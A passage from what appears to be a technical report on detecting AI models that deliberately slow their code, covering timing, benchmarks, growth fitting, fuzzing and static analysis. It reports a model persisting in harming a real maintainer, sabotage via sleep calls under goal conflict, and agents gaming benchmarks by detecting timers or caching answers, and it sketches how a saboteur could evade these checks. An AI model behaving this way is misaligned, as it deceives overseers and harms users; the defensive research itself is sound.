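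In the GitHub case, AISI could not establish when Mythos 5 understood that its actions were real. According to Kumari, AISI's follow-up found that the model often reasoned that real targets were simulated and used this to justify the attack. But it also continued after being repeatedly informed that the targets were real people with no part in the test, and it often acknowledged that it could harm them. A mistaken belief that the maintainer was fictional cannot explain those runs, and if he had accepted the code, it could have harmed him whatever the model believed.

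## Measuring speed by running the code

To find out whether a model slowed its code, a tester needs to measure each program's speed. One way is to time the program as it runs, but the result also depends on the machine, the input and whatever else the processor was doing. The result also means little without a baseline, because models often write slow programs even when they have no incentive to.

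### A fair timing

Speed tests first check that code is correct, because a wrong program can be fast just by skipping the work. In *SWE-FFICIENCY*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to speed up nine widely used Python libraries. In pandas, a data-analysis library, agents made a function return a table unchanged instead of running a calculation on each group of its rows. To catch such changes, the researchers ran the library's own tests that run the relevant code, a median of 7,723 per task. They had already run these tests ten times to remove any that passed or failed at random.

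Both programs then have to run on the same machine, isolated from other work. Ma and colleagues gave each run 16 gigabytes of memory and four virtual processors, each on a separate physical core. The software that managed the runs used other cores, and everything was installed before timing began.

Measuring a program's speed requires inputs that take a lot of computation. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, give the example of a function that checks whether a number is prime. A large random number is a poor test because it usually has a small divisor, so the function stops almost at once. A large prime forces the function to try every candidate divisor. For each task, they had a language model write a small program that produced hard inputs of any requested size. They then doubled the size until some correct solution hit a limit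 of 20 seconds or 16 gigabytes of memory.

The tester runs the program many times, does the same with a *reference solution* (a trusted implementation), and divides one average time by the other. Suppose the reference duplicate-finder takes 0.20 seconds on average over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.004 seconds, and the program under test takes 0.50 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The ratio R is 2.5, and its standard error is roughly

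R × √[((s₁/T₁)² + (s₂/T₂)²) / n]

where T and s are the average and standard deviation for each program and n is the number of runs. Here that is 2.5 × √[(0.04² + 0.02²)/30], or about 0.02, so the tester can report a ratio of 2.5 with a 95% range of about 2.46 to 2.54.

The range from repeated runs of one program covers only the noise in timing that program. If the model writes the function again, the new version might take 1.2 times or four times as long as the reference. To draw conclusions about the model, the tester has to time many of its programs and report the spread among them as well.

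### Noise, and counting instructions

*Wall-clock time* is the time between the start and end of a run. It varies even when the same program runs twice on the same machine, because the operating system switches between jobs, background programs compete for the processor, and the cache may or may not already hold the data. Liu and colleagues timed each of their solutions five times on a desktop computer with nothing else important running. The shortest runs varied far more, relative to their length, than the long ones. Tiny test inputs therefore make the timing less reliable, and they also hide the difference between two algorithms.

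When each program is timed only once, random variation can look like a real difference in speed. Mercury, one of the four benchmarks that Le and colleagues re-examined, originally timed each program once. In one example, it labels a program as the faster version of another, although the only change is the arrangement of some conditions. Le and colleagues timed each version 30 times and compared the times using the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether one version's times tend to be lower than the other's. They also computed an effect size, Cliff's delta. Thirty runs of each program make 900 possible pairs, and delta is the number of pairs in which one program was faster, minus the number in which the other was, divided by 900. Delta was 0.1 for the Mercury example, which corresponds to a split of about 495 to 405, and chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.18).

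Some researchers count the instructions a program executes instead of timing it, using counters built into modern processors. Liu and colleagues did this in EvalPerf, their benchmark of 121 Python tasks. Repeated runs differed by at most a few hundred instructions, while many of the tests needed billions. When they scored three models on four quite different machines, the scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.4% of their average.

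An instruction count doesn't measure the time a program spends waiting. In Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4 under a goal conflict, some of the sabotage consisted of calls to `time.sleep()`. A sleeping program executes almost no instructions, so a ten-second pause would barely change the count. The count would also leave out the time a program spends waiting for replies to a thousand unnecessary requests to a remote server.

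The count also treats an instruction whose data is in the cache the same as one that has to wait for main memory. The six matrix-multiplication programs described at the start do the same arithmetic and should execute roughly the same number of instructions, yet the slowest took 17 times as long as the fastest. A tester should probably record both running time and instruction count. If the running time rises sharply and the count doesn't, the tester should look for waiting or poor use of memory.

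### Memory and energy

Qing, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *EFFIBENCH-X*, measured memory in two ways, sampling it every tenth of a millisecond. *Peak memory* is the most the program used at any moment, and it determines whether the program fits on a given device. The *memory integral* adds up memory use over the whole run:

A = ∫ M(t) dt

where M(t) is the memory in use at time t. A program that holds 100 megabytes for ten seconds has an integral of 1,000 megabyte-seconds. One that holds 400 megabytes for one second has an integral of 400, although its peak is four times as high. A model could degrade either figure while leaving the running time alone.

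Slower code usually uses more energy, because energy is average power multiplied by time. However, a program that spreads its work over eight cores can finish sooner and still use more energy than a version that runs on one. Many processors can estimate their own energy use, but EffiBench-X, EvalPerf and SWE-fficiency don't include energy in their scores.

### Three ways to score speed

EffiBench-X has 623 problems from programming competitions, each in six languages. If T_H is the running time of the human solution and T_L that of the model's, the score for one problem is

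s = T_H / T_L, limited to at most 1

A program scores 0 if it is wrong, crashes or runs longer than ten seconds. Suppose the human solution takes 2 seconds on each of three problems. If the model's programs take 4 seconds on the first problem and 1 second on the second, and its third program is wrong, the model scores 0.5, 1 and 0, for an average of 50%.

The human times are a demanding standard because Qing and colleagues used the fastest expert solution they had for each problem. When they had no human solution in a language, they had a model translate one from another language and told it to keep the same algorithm.

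EvalPerf ranks a program's speed among other correct programs instead of computing a ratio of running times. Liu and colleagues collected solutions from 21 open models and grouped those of similar speed. Suppose the groups, from slowest to fastest, hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the solutions. A new program that is faster than the slowest member of the third group, but not the slowest member of the fourth, scores 40 + 30 + 20 = 90%.

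The ranking avoids a problem with averaging speedups. Suppose model A's code runs at half the speed of model B's on 99 tasks and at 100 times the speed on one. The average speedup is (99 × 0.5 + 100)/100, or about 1.5, which makes A look faster even though it was slower on 99 of the 100 tasks. But a rank doesn't show how large the difference is. A program slightly slower than every reference scores 0, and so does one a thousand times slower. The top score also means only that the code matches the best code those models wrote.

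SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks based on changes that human experts made to speed up nine libraries. An agent gets the old code and a slow example, and its score is its speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert made the example 5 times as fast and the agent made it 1.2 times as fast, the agent scores 1.2/5 = 0.24. A patch that breaks the tests counts as a speedup of 1, so on this task it would score 1/5 = 0.2, only slightly below the working patch's score.

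Ma and colleagues combine the scores with a *harmonic mean*, the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/score, which gives low scores heavy weight. The minimum score for a task is 0.001, which adds 1,000 to the sum, while matching the expert adds 1. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and got the minimum on one would therefore score 498/1,497, or 0.33. This could happen because the largest expert speedup in the set is about 249,000 times, and an agent that found no improvement on that task would get the minimum.

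All three scores work for ranking models, but they can hide details that matter when investigating sabotage. For example, EffiBench-X gives a correct program that takes eleven seconds the same score as a wrong one. For such investigations, it is better to report the pass rate separately and keep each correct program's time ratio.

### How slow honest code is

On EffiBench-X, the best model for speed, Qwen3-32B, scored 62%, which Qing and colleagues describe as about 62% of human efficiency. But the model solved only 70% of the problems, and each one it missed counted as zero. Dividing the score by the share of correct programs gives the average for the correct ones alone:

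| Model | Speed score | Correct programs | Average score of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.2% | 70.4% | 88% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.8% | 56.2% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.3% | 72.8% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.8% | 79.4% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 43.6% | 56% |

When Qwen3-32B got a problem right, its code was usually not much slower than the fastest human solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more problems than any other model but wrote noticeably slower code. Part of that gap may exist because each model solved a different set of problems, and the harder ones may leave more room for slow solutions. For this reason, Liu and colleagues recommend comparing models only on tasks that both have solved.

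The result also depends on the programming language. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct programs averaged 83% in Python and 53% in C++. An investigator who used the Python figure as the baseline for the model's C++ could mistake this ordinary difference for sabotage.

SWE-fficiency's results look much worse. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.225, where 1 would match the expert's speed. The score is low mostly because the harmonic mean gives heavy weight to the worst tasks. The agent beat the expert with 43% of its patches. Another 47% improved on the original code without matching the expert, 1% made it slower, and 9% failed the tests.

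The published scores also call for some caution. Re-timing the same patches three times changed the scores by less than 1%, but this doesn't measure how much they would change if the agents did the tasks again. The paper gives GPT-5 mini's score as 0.019 in one place and 0.039 in another. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, and those in EffiBench-X are older, so current models may well do better.

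*TRACE* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied translation between C++, Java and Python, where the model already has a working program to copy. Of the correct translations from 28 models, 23.5% either took more than twice as long to run as the most efficient translation or used substantially more memory. This is probably the most useful figure for judging sabotage, because a rule that treated anything over twice the best time as suspicious could flag up to about a quarter of honest translations.

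Some of those translations were far more than twice as slow. In one case, two models translated a C++ program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly halving and subtracting. Both translations took 0.02 seconds on small tests. On a pair of numbers just over two billion, one still took 0.02 seconds, but CodeLlama's took 11.20 seconds because it had moved the halving step out of the loop. This change would look a lot like sabotage if it came from a model already under suspicion.

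#### Where the slowness comes from

Gong and colleagues examined 327 inefficient translations by hand. They attributed 66.4% to poor use of the target language's features, 21.7% to poor management of memory and other resources, and 11.9% to changes in the algorithm. The last figure is low presumably because the original program supplied the algorithm.

When a model has to choose its own method, the algorithm matters more. Qing and colleagues sorted the causes of slow code from three models. A poor algorithm accounted for 28% to 37% of cases, repeating the same computation for 23% to 30%, and a clumsy implementation for 16% to 29%. The wrong data structure, as in the version of the duplicate-finder that used a list instead of a set, accounted for only 6% to 8%. A saboteur could also use any of these faults, so the type of fault is weak evidence of intent.

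In large codebases, agents often worked on the wrong part of the program. For the five systems that Ma and colleagues profiled, functions the agent never edited accounted for more than 68% of the runtime the experts saved. Agents also tended to add shortcuts for easy cases. In one task, the expert made a pandas comparison 20.5 times as fast by avoiding a slow conversion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead added a shortcut for data with no missing values, which made the example 2.3 times as fast.

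The agents also tended to stop early. When their result fell short of the expert's, they had typically used 30 to 50 of their 100 allowed steps. Claude Opus 4.8 did much the same in Anthropic's training-speed test. It is hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether it settled for the first improvement or deliberately held back.

Asking models for fast code doesn't stop them from writing slow code. Liu and colleagues told models to write a fast implementation and saw no consistent or noticeable gain in speed, though these models dated from 2023 and early 2024. Gong and colleagues tried several kinds of prompt on newer models and got modest gains at best. If a model writes slow code when asked for fast code, that is therefore only weak evidence that it was unwilling to write faster code.

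#### A baseline for one model

The model being tested needs its own baseline, even when published figures are available. As in a propensity test, the baseline should come from the same tasks without the feature that might provoke sabotage, in the same language and with the same settings. Suppose 24 of 100 baseline programs take more than twice as long as the reference, and 40 of 100 do so when the feature is present. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 1.5% of the time. But 24 of those 40 programs would probably have been slow anyway, and the timings can't show which ones.

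The baseline also has to be recent. Le and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Islam and colleagues on 298 exercises that all 20 tested models could solve. The reference solutions took 74 milliseconds on average, DeepSeek-V3's took 76 and GPT-4 Turbo's took 148. That gives a multiplier of about 2.0 for GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, and 1.02 for the newer DeepSeek-V3. A tester who still expected a factor of two could miss a current model whose code ran twice as slowly as it should.

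### Inputs that are too easy

A baseline can also be wrong because the tests didn't put enough load on the code. In July 2026, Le and colleagues found that only about 6% of the supposedly faster programs in four benchmarks were measurably faster on the benchmarks' own tests. Weak tests may not fully explain this result. Most of the programs came from EffiBench, a Python-only benchmark that came before EffiBench-X, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had written its "fast" versions, so many of them may not have been fast. The researchers also counted a faster version as showing no improvement if it timed out or failed tests that the original passed.

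They then had language models write harder tests for 1,345 of the tasks that had shown no difference. The faster version was measurably faster on 24% of these tasks with DeepSeek-V3.1's tests and on 25% with GPT-4o's. For at least some of the tasks, then, the difference was real but the original inputs were too small to show it.

Harder inputs also made a large difference for Liu and colleagues. Correct solutions fell into at least four levels of speed on only 25 tasks with the most demanding inputs from an existing set of correctness tests, but on 121 tasks with inputs designed to be slow to process.

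Generated inputs don't always show a real speedup. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash each expert's change to a library and asked it to write an example that would show the improvement. In 47% of cases, its example showed no significant speedup. Human-written examples showed a larger improvement than the model's 76% of the time, although their writers had also read the experts' discussions, which the model had not seen.

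Easy inputs can hide sabotage because they make slow code look normal. They do this in both the baseline and the suspect group, so comparing the two shows no suspicious difference. Even a demanding input gives the running time at only one point, so it doesn't show how the time grows or what the worst case is.

### Code that detects the timer

While Ma and colleagues were developing their benchmark, some agents wrote patches that were fast only when they were being timed. A Python program can inspect its *call stack*, the list of functions that have started but not finished. These patches checked it for `timeit`, Python's standard timing tool, or for a function named `workload`, the benchmark's name for its slow example. If they found either, they took a shortcut. Otherwise, the library would have been as slow as before.

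Other patches saved the answer from the first timed run and returned it in later ones. If a calculation takes 10 seconds and the tester runs it ten times in the same process, the average falls to about 1 second, although the calculation is no faster.

The researchers responded to the stack inspection by scanning every patch for newly added code that examines the call stack, including code that imports the necessary tools under another name. Any patch with such code counts as incorrect. The scan ignores inspection code that was already in the library, and it ignores new files that nothing else in the patch imports, since agents often leave harmless debugging scripts behind. The scan flagged none of the experts' patches. Patches can still choose a method according to the size or type of the input, because experts do that too.

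To keep saved answers from speeding up later repetitions, they changed the timing program to run each repetition in a new process, which discards anything the previous one kept in memory. But in one of their examples, each process calls the function five times, so a saved answer could still speed up the last four calls. A patch could also write its answers to disk and read them back in the next run, since starting a new process doesn't delete files. A careful tester would restore the disk between repetitions and, for functions slow enough to time with a single call, call the function only once in each process.

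The agents in this study were trying to make their code look faster than it was because they had been asked for speed. A model that wanted to conceal slow code could use the same check to run the good algorithm under `timeit` and the bad one everywhere else. The timing would be accurate and repeatable, but it wouldn't show how slowly the code runs in normal use. One precaution is to also time the code inside the real application, with nothing in the call stack that resembles a test, and compare the two results.

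## Finding slowness that ordinary timing misses

A timing covers only one input, so it can miss slowness that appears only on large or rare inputs. A tester can find it by measuring how the running time grows with input size, searching for inputs that make the program run slowest, analysing the code without running it, or having a language model read it.

### Growth fitting

In *growth fitting*, the tester runs the program at several input sizes and estimates how fast the time rises. If the time follows a power law, T = a·nᵇ, two measurements are enough to find the exponent:

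b = log(T₂/T₁) / log(n₂/n₁)

On a graph with logarithmic axes, b is the slope of the line. At 100 million steps a second, the pairwise duplicate-finder takes about 5 milliseconds on 1,000 different items and 20 milliseconds on 2,000. Doubling n quadruples the time, so the slope is log 4 / log 2 = 2. The set version has a slope of about 1.

Sedgewick and Wayne explain in their university lecture *Analysis of Algorithms* that when running time follows the power law aN^b, the algorithm and the data determine b, while the hardware and system software affect a. Since b is the slope of running time against input size on a log-log plot, slopes from different machines are easier to compare than times.

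Fixed costs hide the slope at small sizes. Suppose the pairwise program also takes 50 milliseconds to start:

| Sizes compared | Times | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 | 0.0500 s and 0.0502 s | 0.00 |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 0.055 s and 0.070 s | 0.35 |
| 10,000 and 20,000 | 0.55 s and 2.05 s | 1.90 |
| 100,000 and 200,000 | 50 s and 200 s | 2.00 |

A tester who stopped at 2,000 items would think the program scaled very well. Sedgewick and Wayne measured the same effect when they timed three nested loops, which should have a slope of 3. The slope was 2.3 when they doubled the input from 250 to 500 numbers, then rose to 2.8 and 2.9, and reached 3.0 at 4,000.

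If larger runs would take too long, the tester can remove the effect of the fixed time c by timing the program at three sizes, n, 2n and 4n. When T(n) = c + a·nᵇ, the ratio (T(4n) − T(2n)) / (T(2n) − T(n)) equals 2ᵇ whatever c is. For the program in the table, sizes of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 give a ratio of 4.0, so the slope b is 2. The times need careful measurement, because subtracting nearly equal times magnifies timing noise.

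Timing noise distorts the slope less when the input sizes are far apart. If one time is 5% too high and the other 5% too low, the slope can be off by 0.14 between n and 2n, but by only 0.02 between n and 100n. With more than two sizes, the tester fits a line through all the points and checks how closely they follow it. *Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms* (2026) advises against relying too heavily on the exponent when R², the share of the variation that the line explains, is below 0.7.

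Some tools count a program's steps instead of timing it. *Empirical Computational Complexity* introduces trend-prof, which counts how often each block of a C or C++ program runs and fits a power law to each count. For a simple sorting program that makes exactly n(n−1)/2 comparisons, it estimated 0.45n^2.02 from lists of 8 to 4,096 numbers and n²/2 from lists of 256 to 128,000.

A power law can't represent a logarithm properly. The number of comparisons the C library's sorting function makes should grow as n log n, but trend-prof fitted 1.5n^1.16, which predicted about 68 million comparisons on four million items. The function made 43 million. This error rarely matters in a search for sabotage, because the difference between O(n) and O(n log n) is usually small compared with the difference between either and O(n²).

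Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025), in *BigO(Bench)*, automated the whole procedure for Python. Their tool takes a function and an example input, enlarges the parts of the input separately and together, and measures the function's running time and memory use. It then chooses the complexity class whose curve fits best, with a slight preference for simpler curves. Its time classes matched a human reviewer's for 84% of 125 sampled programs. That is accurate enough to pick out programs for closer inspection, but a tester should check each result.

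Growth fitting needs code that runs, a sensible measure of size and suitable data. The data is easy to get wrong. Suppose a tester fills the lists with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. The pairwise function compares the first item with each later one, so it finds a match after about 1,000 comparisons on average, whether the list has 100,000 items or a million. The fitted slope would be close to 0, although the function is quadratic on lists without duplicates.

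Measuring the slope also misses slowdowns that don't change it. A program that does every step fifty times has the same slope as one that does each step once, and a fixed ten-second pause looks like a slow start. If the program switches to a worse algorithm above a million items, tests up to 100,000 will not show it. A slope of 2 also doesn't prove that code is degraded, since some jobs, such as listing every pair of items, take quadratic time however well someone writes the code.

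### Searching for the worst input

Some programs are fast on nearly all inputs but extremely slow on a few. If an outsider can send one of the slow inputs and force the program to do a very large amount of work, security researchers call the flaw an *algorithmic complexity vulnerability*. Testers can look for these flaws with a *fuzzer*, a tool that runs a program on many automatically altered inputs. Most fuzzers look for crashes and keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code. This doesn't help much in finding slow inputs, because they usually make the program repeat the same code many times.

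*SlowFuzz* (Petsios, Keromytis and colleagues, 2017) uses fuzzing to search for inputs that make a program do more work. It alters an input, counts the instructions the program executes, and keeps the new input if the count goes up. For example, the work done by one version of quicksort depends on the order of the list. This version splits the list into the items smaller and larger than the first one, then sorts each part the same way. On a shuffled list of n items, the parts are usually of reasonable size and the work grows as n log n. On a list already in order, every split leaves all the remaining items on one side, so the work grows as n².

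The fuzzer SlowFuzz can find inputs that make quicksort slow without any information about how the algorithm works. In an example from Petsios and colleagues, sorting [8, 5, 3, 7, 9] executes 37 lines of code. Changing the 8 to a 1 raises the count to 52, so SlowFuzz keeps that change and builds on it until it reaches a fully sorted list.

On 64-byte inputs, SlowFuzz got to about 84% of the worst possible slowdown for this quicksort. The results for real software varied a lot:

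- It made Apple's quicksort 3.3 times as slow as on the fastest input seen, but NetBSD's only 8.7% slower.
- It found files of at most 250 bytes that took the compression program bzip2 about 0.2 seconds to unpack instead of 0.0006, a slowdown of about 300 times. For the first hour it had found nothing significant.
- After 40 hours on PHP's hash table, it had found 20 collisions among 64 keys, against a theoretical maximum of 64.

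A failed search is weak evidence of safety. In the bzip2 test, a tester who gave up after an hour would have missed the slowdown. This kind of search also needs inputs that are partly right to run slower than average. It can work toward a sorted list because a nearly sorted one is already slow. If a saboteur made the program slow only when the input contained eight particular bytes, getting seven right would change the instruction count little or not at all, and each random guess would have about a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of success. Fuzzers that also track the comparisons inside the program can do better against such a trigger.

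#### Inputs that target a weakness

*Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WEDGE, a tool that uses a language model to suggest where a fuzzer should look for slow inputs. One example program in the paper checks whether a·x + b·y = c has a solution in non-negative whole numbers by trying values of x and y in two nested loops of up to 10,000 steps each. With a = b = 1 and c = 10,000, it finds an answer within about two passes of the inner loop. The input a = b = 2 and c = 9,999 is no larger, but it has no solution because the left side is always even, so the program tries more than ten million combinations.

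WEDGE starts with two similar inputs, one fast and one slow, and records how often each line of the program runs on each. A language model compares the records and writes a condition that should make the program slow, such as "the list is in reverse order". WEDGE inserts a check for that condition into the program. An ordinary fuzzer, which favours inputs that reach new code, will then favour inputs that meet the condition.

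The researchers tested this on 33,020 C++ programs for 154 competition problems. On average, WEDGE's inputs made the programs execute 84.5% more instructions than did inputs from an adapted version of Liu and colleagues' method, which enlarges the input until the program has difficulty processing it. Compared with the problems' original tests, WEDGE's inputs slowed the programs by an average of 363 times, but the median was only 1.65 times. The original tests were therefore adequate for many programs but far too weak for some, and a tester can't tell in advance which programs those are.

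Better inputs can also change whether code is judged efficient. Yang and colleagues re-tested programs that other models had supposedly sped up. When they used WEDGE's tests instead of the original ones, the share of programs that executed noticeably fewer instructions rose from 4.4% to 30.4% for one model, but only from 16.2% to 18.8% for another.

WEDGE spent an hour fuzzing each program, in addition to running the model. It also needs existing inputs to compare, and it could not produce tests for 93 of the 300 problems the researchers first selected. Both WEDGE and SlowFuzz look for inputs that maximise the number of instructions executed, so their searches would not favour a rare input that makes a program sleep.

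### Analysing the code without running it

*Static analysis* works from the text of the program. To bound how long a program takes, a tool works out the most times each loop can repeat, multiplies the bounds of nested loops, and adds the running time of the functions they call. For the pairwise duplicate-finder, each loop runs at most n times, so the bound is O(n²). This covers every input, including rare ones, without test data.

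The bound can be far too high. Consider this loop over two sorted lists, each of length n:

```python
j = 0
for i in range(n):
    while j < n and a[j] < b[i]:
        j += 1
```

The code is linear despite its nested loops, because `j` never goes back to zero and the inner line runs at most n times in total. A tool that only multiplies the loops will get O(n²) and raise a false alarm. A tool also has to account for the running time of each library call. For the line `if x in seen` in Python, it has to determine whether `seen` is a set or a list.

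No tool can get every program right. Take any program Q and build this function from it:

```python
def f(data):
    n = len(data)
    if finishes_within(Q, n):
        for i in range(n):
            for j in range(n):
                pass
```

Here `finishes_within` runs Q for up to n steps, which takes time roughly proportional to n, and reports whether it finished. f takes roughly linear time if Q never finishes, and quadratic time for every large enough n if it does. A tool that could always distinguish linear code from quadratic code could therefore determine whether any program Q ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide this. On hard cases, real tools return no answer or a bound that may be much too high or sometimes too low. A saboteur could exploit this by writing loops that are hard to analyse, though strange loops may attract a reviewer's attention.

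#### Vulnerable text patterns

Static analysis works better on *regular expressions*, the patterns programs use to check or search text, because they are much simpler than programs. A badly chosen pattern can take extremely long to run on a crafted string, and attacks that exploit this are called *ReDoS*, short for regular-expression denial of service.

The pattern `(a+)+` is a standard example. It matches one or more groups, each with one or more letters a. Given 30 a's followed by a b, the text as a whole does not match, but many matching programs reject it only after *backtracking*, which means trying each way to divide the a's into groups. There are 2²⁹ ways, or about 537 million, and each additional a doubles the number. Some matchers avoid backtracking and run in linear time, but those in the standard libraries of Python and Java backtrack.

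Wüstholz, Olivo and colleagues (2017) turned this into an exact test in *Static Detection of DoS Vulnerabilities in Programs that use Regular Expressions*. They represent a pattern as a diagram of states connected by arrows, each of which uses up one character. Matching can take exponential time if a reachable state has two different routes back to itself that use up the same text, and the match can still fail afterward. Each repetition of that text doubles the number of routes to try. Their tool also works out which strings would trigger the problem.

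A slow pattern does no harm if the text that triggers it can't reach it, so their tool, Rexploiter, also tracks user input through the program. In their example, a web form checks an email address against a slow pattern, but only after rejecting addresses longer than 254 characters. Rexploiter calculates that an attack needs a longer string, so it does not report the email check. It does report the comment box, which has no such limit. In 150 Java programs from GitHub, it found 41 exploitable vulnerabilities, with a false positive rate of 11%.

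On a similar job, with 25 fixed patterns from web firewalls, SlowFuzz found text that slowed matching by only 8% to 25%. Those patterns may not have had a very slow case to find, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But when a specialised analyser exists for a type of fault, it makes sense to run it before a general search.

### Reading by a language model

A language model can read code that a static analyser cannot handle, and can use comments, names and its knowledge of libraries. It does not need a working program or test data. But its answer may be wrong, and nothing in the answer shows whether it is.

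Chambon and colleagues asked 14 models for the time complexity of human solutions to programming problems. The best, a version of DeepSeek-R1, was right 64.2% of the time. Always answering O(n) would have scored 39.5%. The researchers scored the models against answers from their own growth-fitting tool, which agreed with a human reviewer only 84% of the time. Even a model that made no mistakes would therefore probably have scored well below 100%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may be considerably better.

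In a second test, the models had to write a correct program with a stated complexity, sometimes one slower than necessary. Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra did best on average. It succeeded in 51.8% of attempts when the target was the fastest known complexity class for the problem, but in 33.5% averaged over all classes. Models tended to give the fast solution even when prompted for a slower one. Chambon and colleagues point out that adding a needless sort would have turned a linear program into an O(n log n) one, but the models did not seem to try this.

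This is some evidence that these older models were bad at slowing code down on request. It probably understates their ability, because hitting an exact complexity class is harder than just making a program slower.

### Model-written inputs and measured results

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowProbe*, let a language model design the test but not decide the result. They were looking for costs hidden inside ordinary library calls, as in this simplified piece of code from CPython, the standard version of Python:

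```python
while s[:1] == '<':
    s = s[1:]
```

Python cannot change a string in place, so `s[1:]` copies every character after the first. For n opening brackets, the loop copies about n²/2 characters in total, even though it is the only loop and seems to remove one character at a time.

ShadowProbe first scans a project for loops, recursion and library calls that may involve hidden computation. For each suspicious function, it collects the other definitions the function needs to run. A language model then writes several *input generators*, small programs that take a size n and produce an input of that size meant to make the function run as slowly as possible. ShadowProbe tries them all and keeps the one that makes the running time grow fastest with n.

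Finally, it times the function over a range of input sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Between 100 and 10,000, for example, it would try 1,000, then 316 and 3,162. It runs each size three times and classifies the growth in running time as low-order (at most n log n), polynomial, exponential or unknown. A mistake by the model can produce a weak test, but a function only counts as slow if the measured times show that it is.

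#### Hits and false alarms

Xie and colleagues tested ShadowProbe on 281 functions from Python's email module. In their own manual review, they found a complexity vulnerability in 69 of the functions and none in the other 212. The table gives counts calculated from their published rates.

| Method | Vulnerable functions found (of 69) | False alarms (of 212) |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowProbe | 49 | 27 |
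| With one input generator instead of several | 37 | 25 |
| Without the surrounding definitions | 36 | 30 |
| Without measurement | 5 | 7 |
| HypoFuzz, a Python fuzzer | 5 | 0 |

Measurement made by far the largest difference. When the model judged the complexity from the code and the proposed test alone, it missed 64 of the 69 vulnerable functions. Models did much better in BigO(Bench), probably in part because competition programs are self-contained, while the slow work in these functions happens in other code. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was fairly cheap, bringing the price to about $0.006 per function, so a stronger one might read the code better. With GPT-4.1 in its place, the full system found 51 vulnerable functions and raised 37 false alarms.

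The false positive rate of 12.7% is a serious problem when real faults are rare. Even though about a quarter of the email functions were vulnerable, 27 of the 76 reports were wrong. If a tester ran ShadowProbe on 1,000 functions, 10 of them needlessly quadratic, the same rates would produce about 7 correct reports and about 126 false alarms. Someone would have to check all 133, although rerunning the tests with more repetitions might remove the false alarms caused by timing noise.

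In five large projects, ShadowProbe found 162 previously unknown cases that survived a manual check, and maintainers had confirmed 84 of them. The number of separate faults is smaller, because several functions in the email module call the same slow parser. One case, in code that Python's developers added in 2013, takes exponential time, and ordinary review and testing had missed it for more than a decade. The code works out a class's ancestry by working out each parent's ancestry from scratch. If every class has the previous two as parents, each extra class multiplies the work by about 1.6.

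### Profiling and a second version

A *profiler* records how much time a program spends in each function or line. It shows where to look for slowness only when run on an input that already makes the program slow. It can also reveal a call to `time.sleep()` if it records waiting time as well as processor time.

Profiling a program on small inputs can miss functions that become slow on larger ones. *Empirical Computational Complexity* describes a function in a program-analysis tool that walked through a whole list to find its last item. The lists grew with the square root of the input size, so the function ranked low in the profile on small and medium inputs but suddenly became a problem on large ones. Fitting a growth curve to each part of the program, as trend-prof does, can reveal such a function before it dominates the running time.

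None of this shows how fast the program ought to be. For that, the tester needs a second version, written from the same specification by a person or another model that hasn't seen the first. The tester then divides the suspect program's time by the second version's, as with a reference solution, but at several input sizes. In the earlier duplicate-finder example, the slow program takes 25 times as long on 1,000 items and 2,500 times as long on 100,000. A ratio that keeps rising means the suspect program has a worse time complexity. If the ratio settles at, say, 17, the two programs scale alike and the suspect one has a needless constant factor, which growth fitting on its own would miss.

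The comparison fails if both versions have the same fault. This is more likely if the same model wrote both, since it may have the same habits or, if it is misaligned, the same reason to degrade the code. A fuzzer could also use the comparison to search for inputs that maximise the ratio of the suspect program's running time to the other program's, rather than the work the suspect program does. This would favour inputs that only the suspect program handles badly over inputs that are hard for any program.

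The table gives a rough judgement of what each method would catch, assuming that the hidden delay is a fixed pause on every run and that the ordinary test data does not include the rare input that triggers the slow path.

| Method | Quadratic loop | Hidden delay | Slow path on a rare input | Needless constant factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth fitting | Yes, with large enough inputs | No, it looks like start-up time | No | No |
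| Worst-case input search | Often, but it may not show the growth | No | Sometimes, if small changes lead toward it | No |
| Static analysis | Often | Yes, if it checks for calls that pause | Often for text patterns, sometimes for other code | Rarely |
| Reading by a language model | Often, unless a library call hides the cost | Probably, if the call is in plain view | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| ShadowProbe | Usually | No | Sometimes, if the growth is steep and the model thinks of the input | No |
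| Profiling | Yes, with large enough inputs | Yes, if it records waiting | No | It shows where the time goes, but not that it is needless |
| Comparison with a second version | Yes, with large enough inputs | Yes | Only if a search supplies the input | Yes |

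## Estimating cost, delay and denial-of-service exposure

An extra 20 milliseconds per call can waste a few dollars a day in one program and nearly a million dollars a month in another. To estimate the harm from a measured slowdown, a tester needs to know how often the code runs, how busy its server is, and whether outsiders can choose its input.

### Processor time

The daily cost of a slowdown is

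cost = calls per day × extra seconds per call ÷ 3,600 × price of a processor-hour

Suppose a website calls a function 50 million times a day, and each call uses 20 milliseconds more processor time than it should. That wastes a million seconds, or about 278 processor-hours, a day. *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, lists $0.05 for an hour of extra time on one virtual processor, for two types of Linux machine. At that rate the waste costs about $14 a day, or $5,070 a year. The cost is similar at the standard price of a newer machine. Holori's *AWS c8i.2xlarge Price* (2026) lists $0.3748 an hour for eight virtual processors, or about $0.047 each. Customers who commit to three years pay about $0.021 each.

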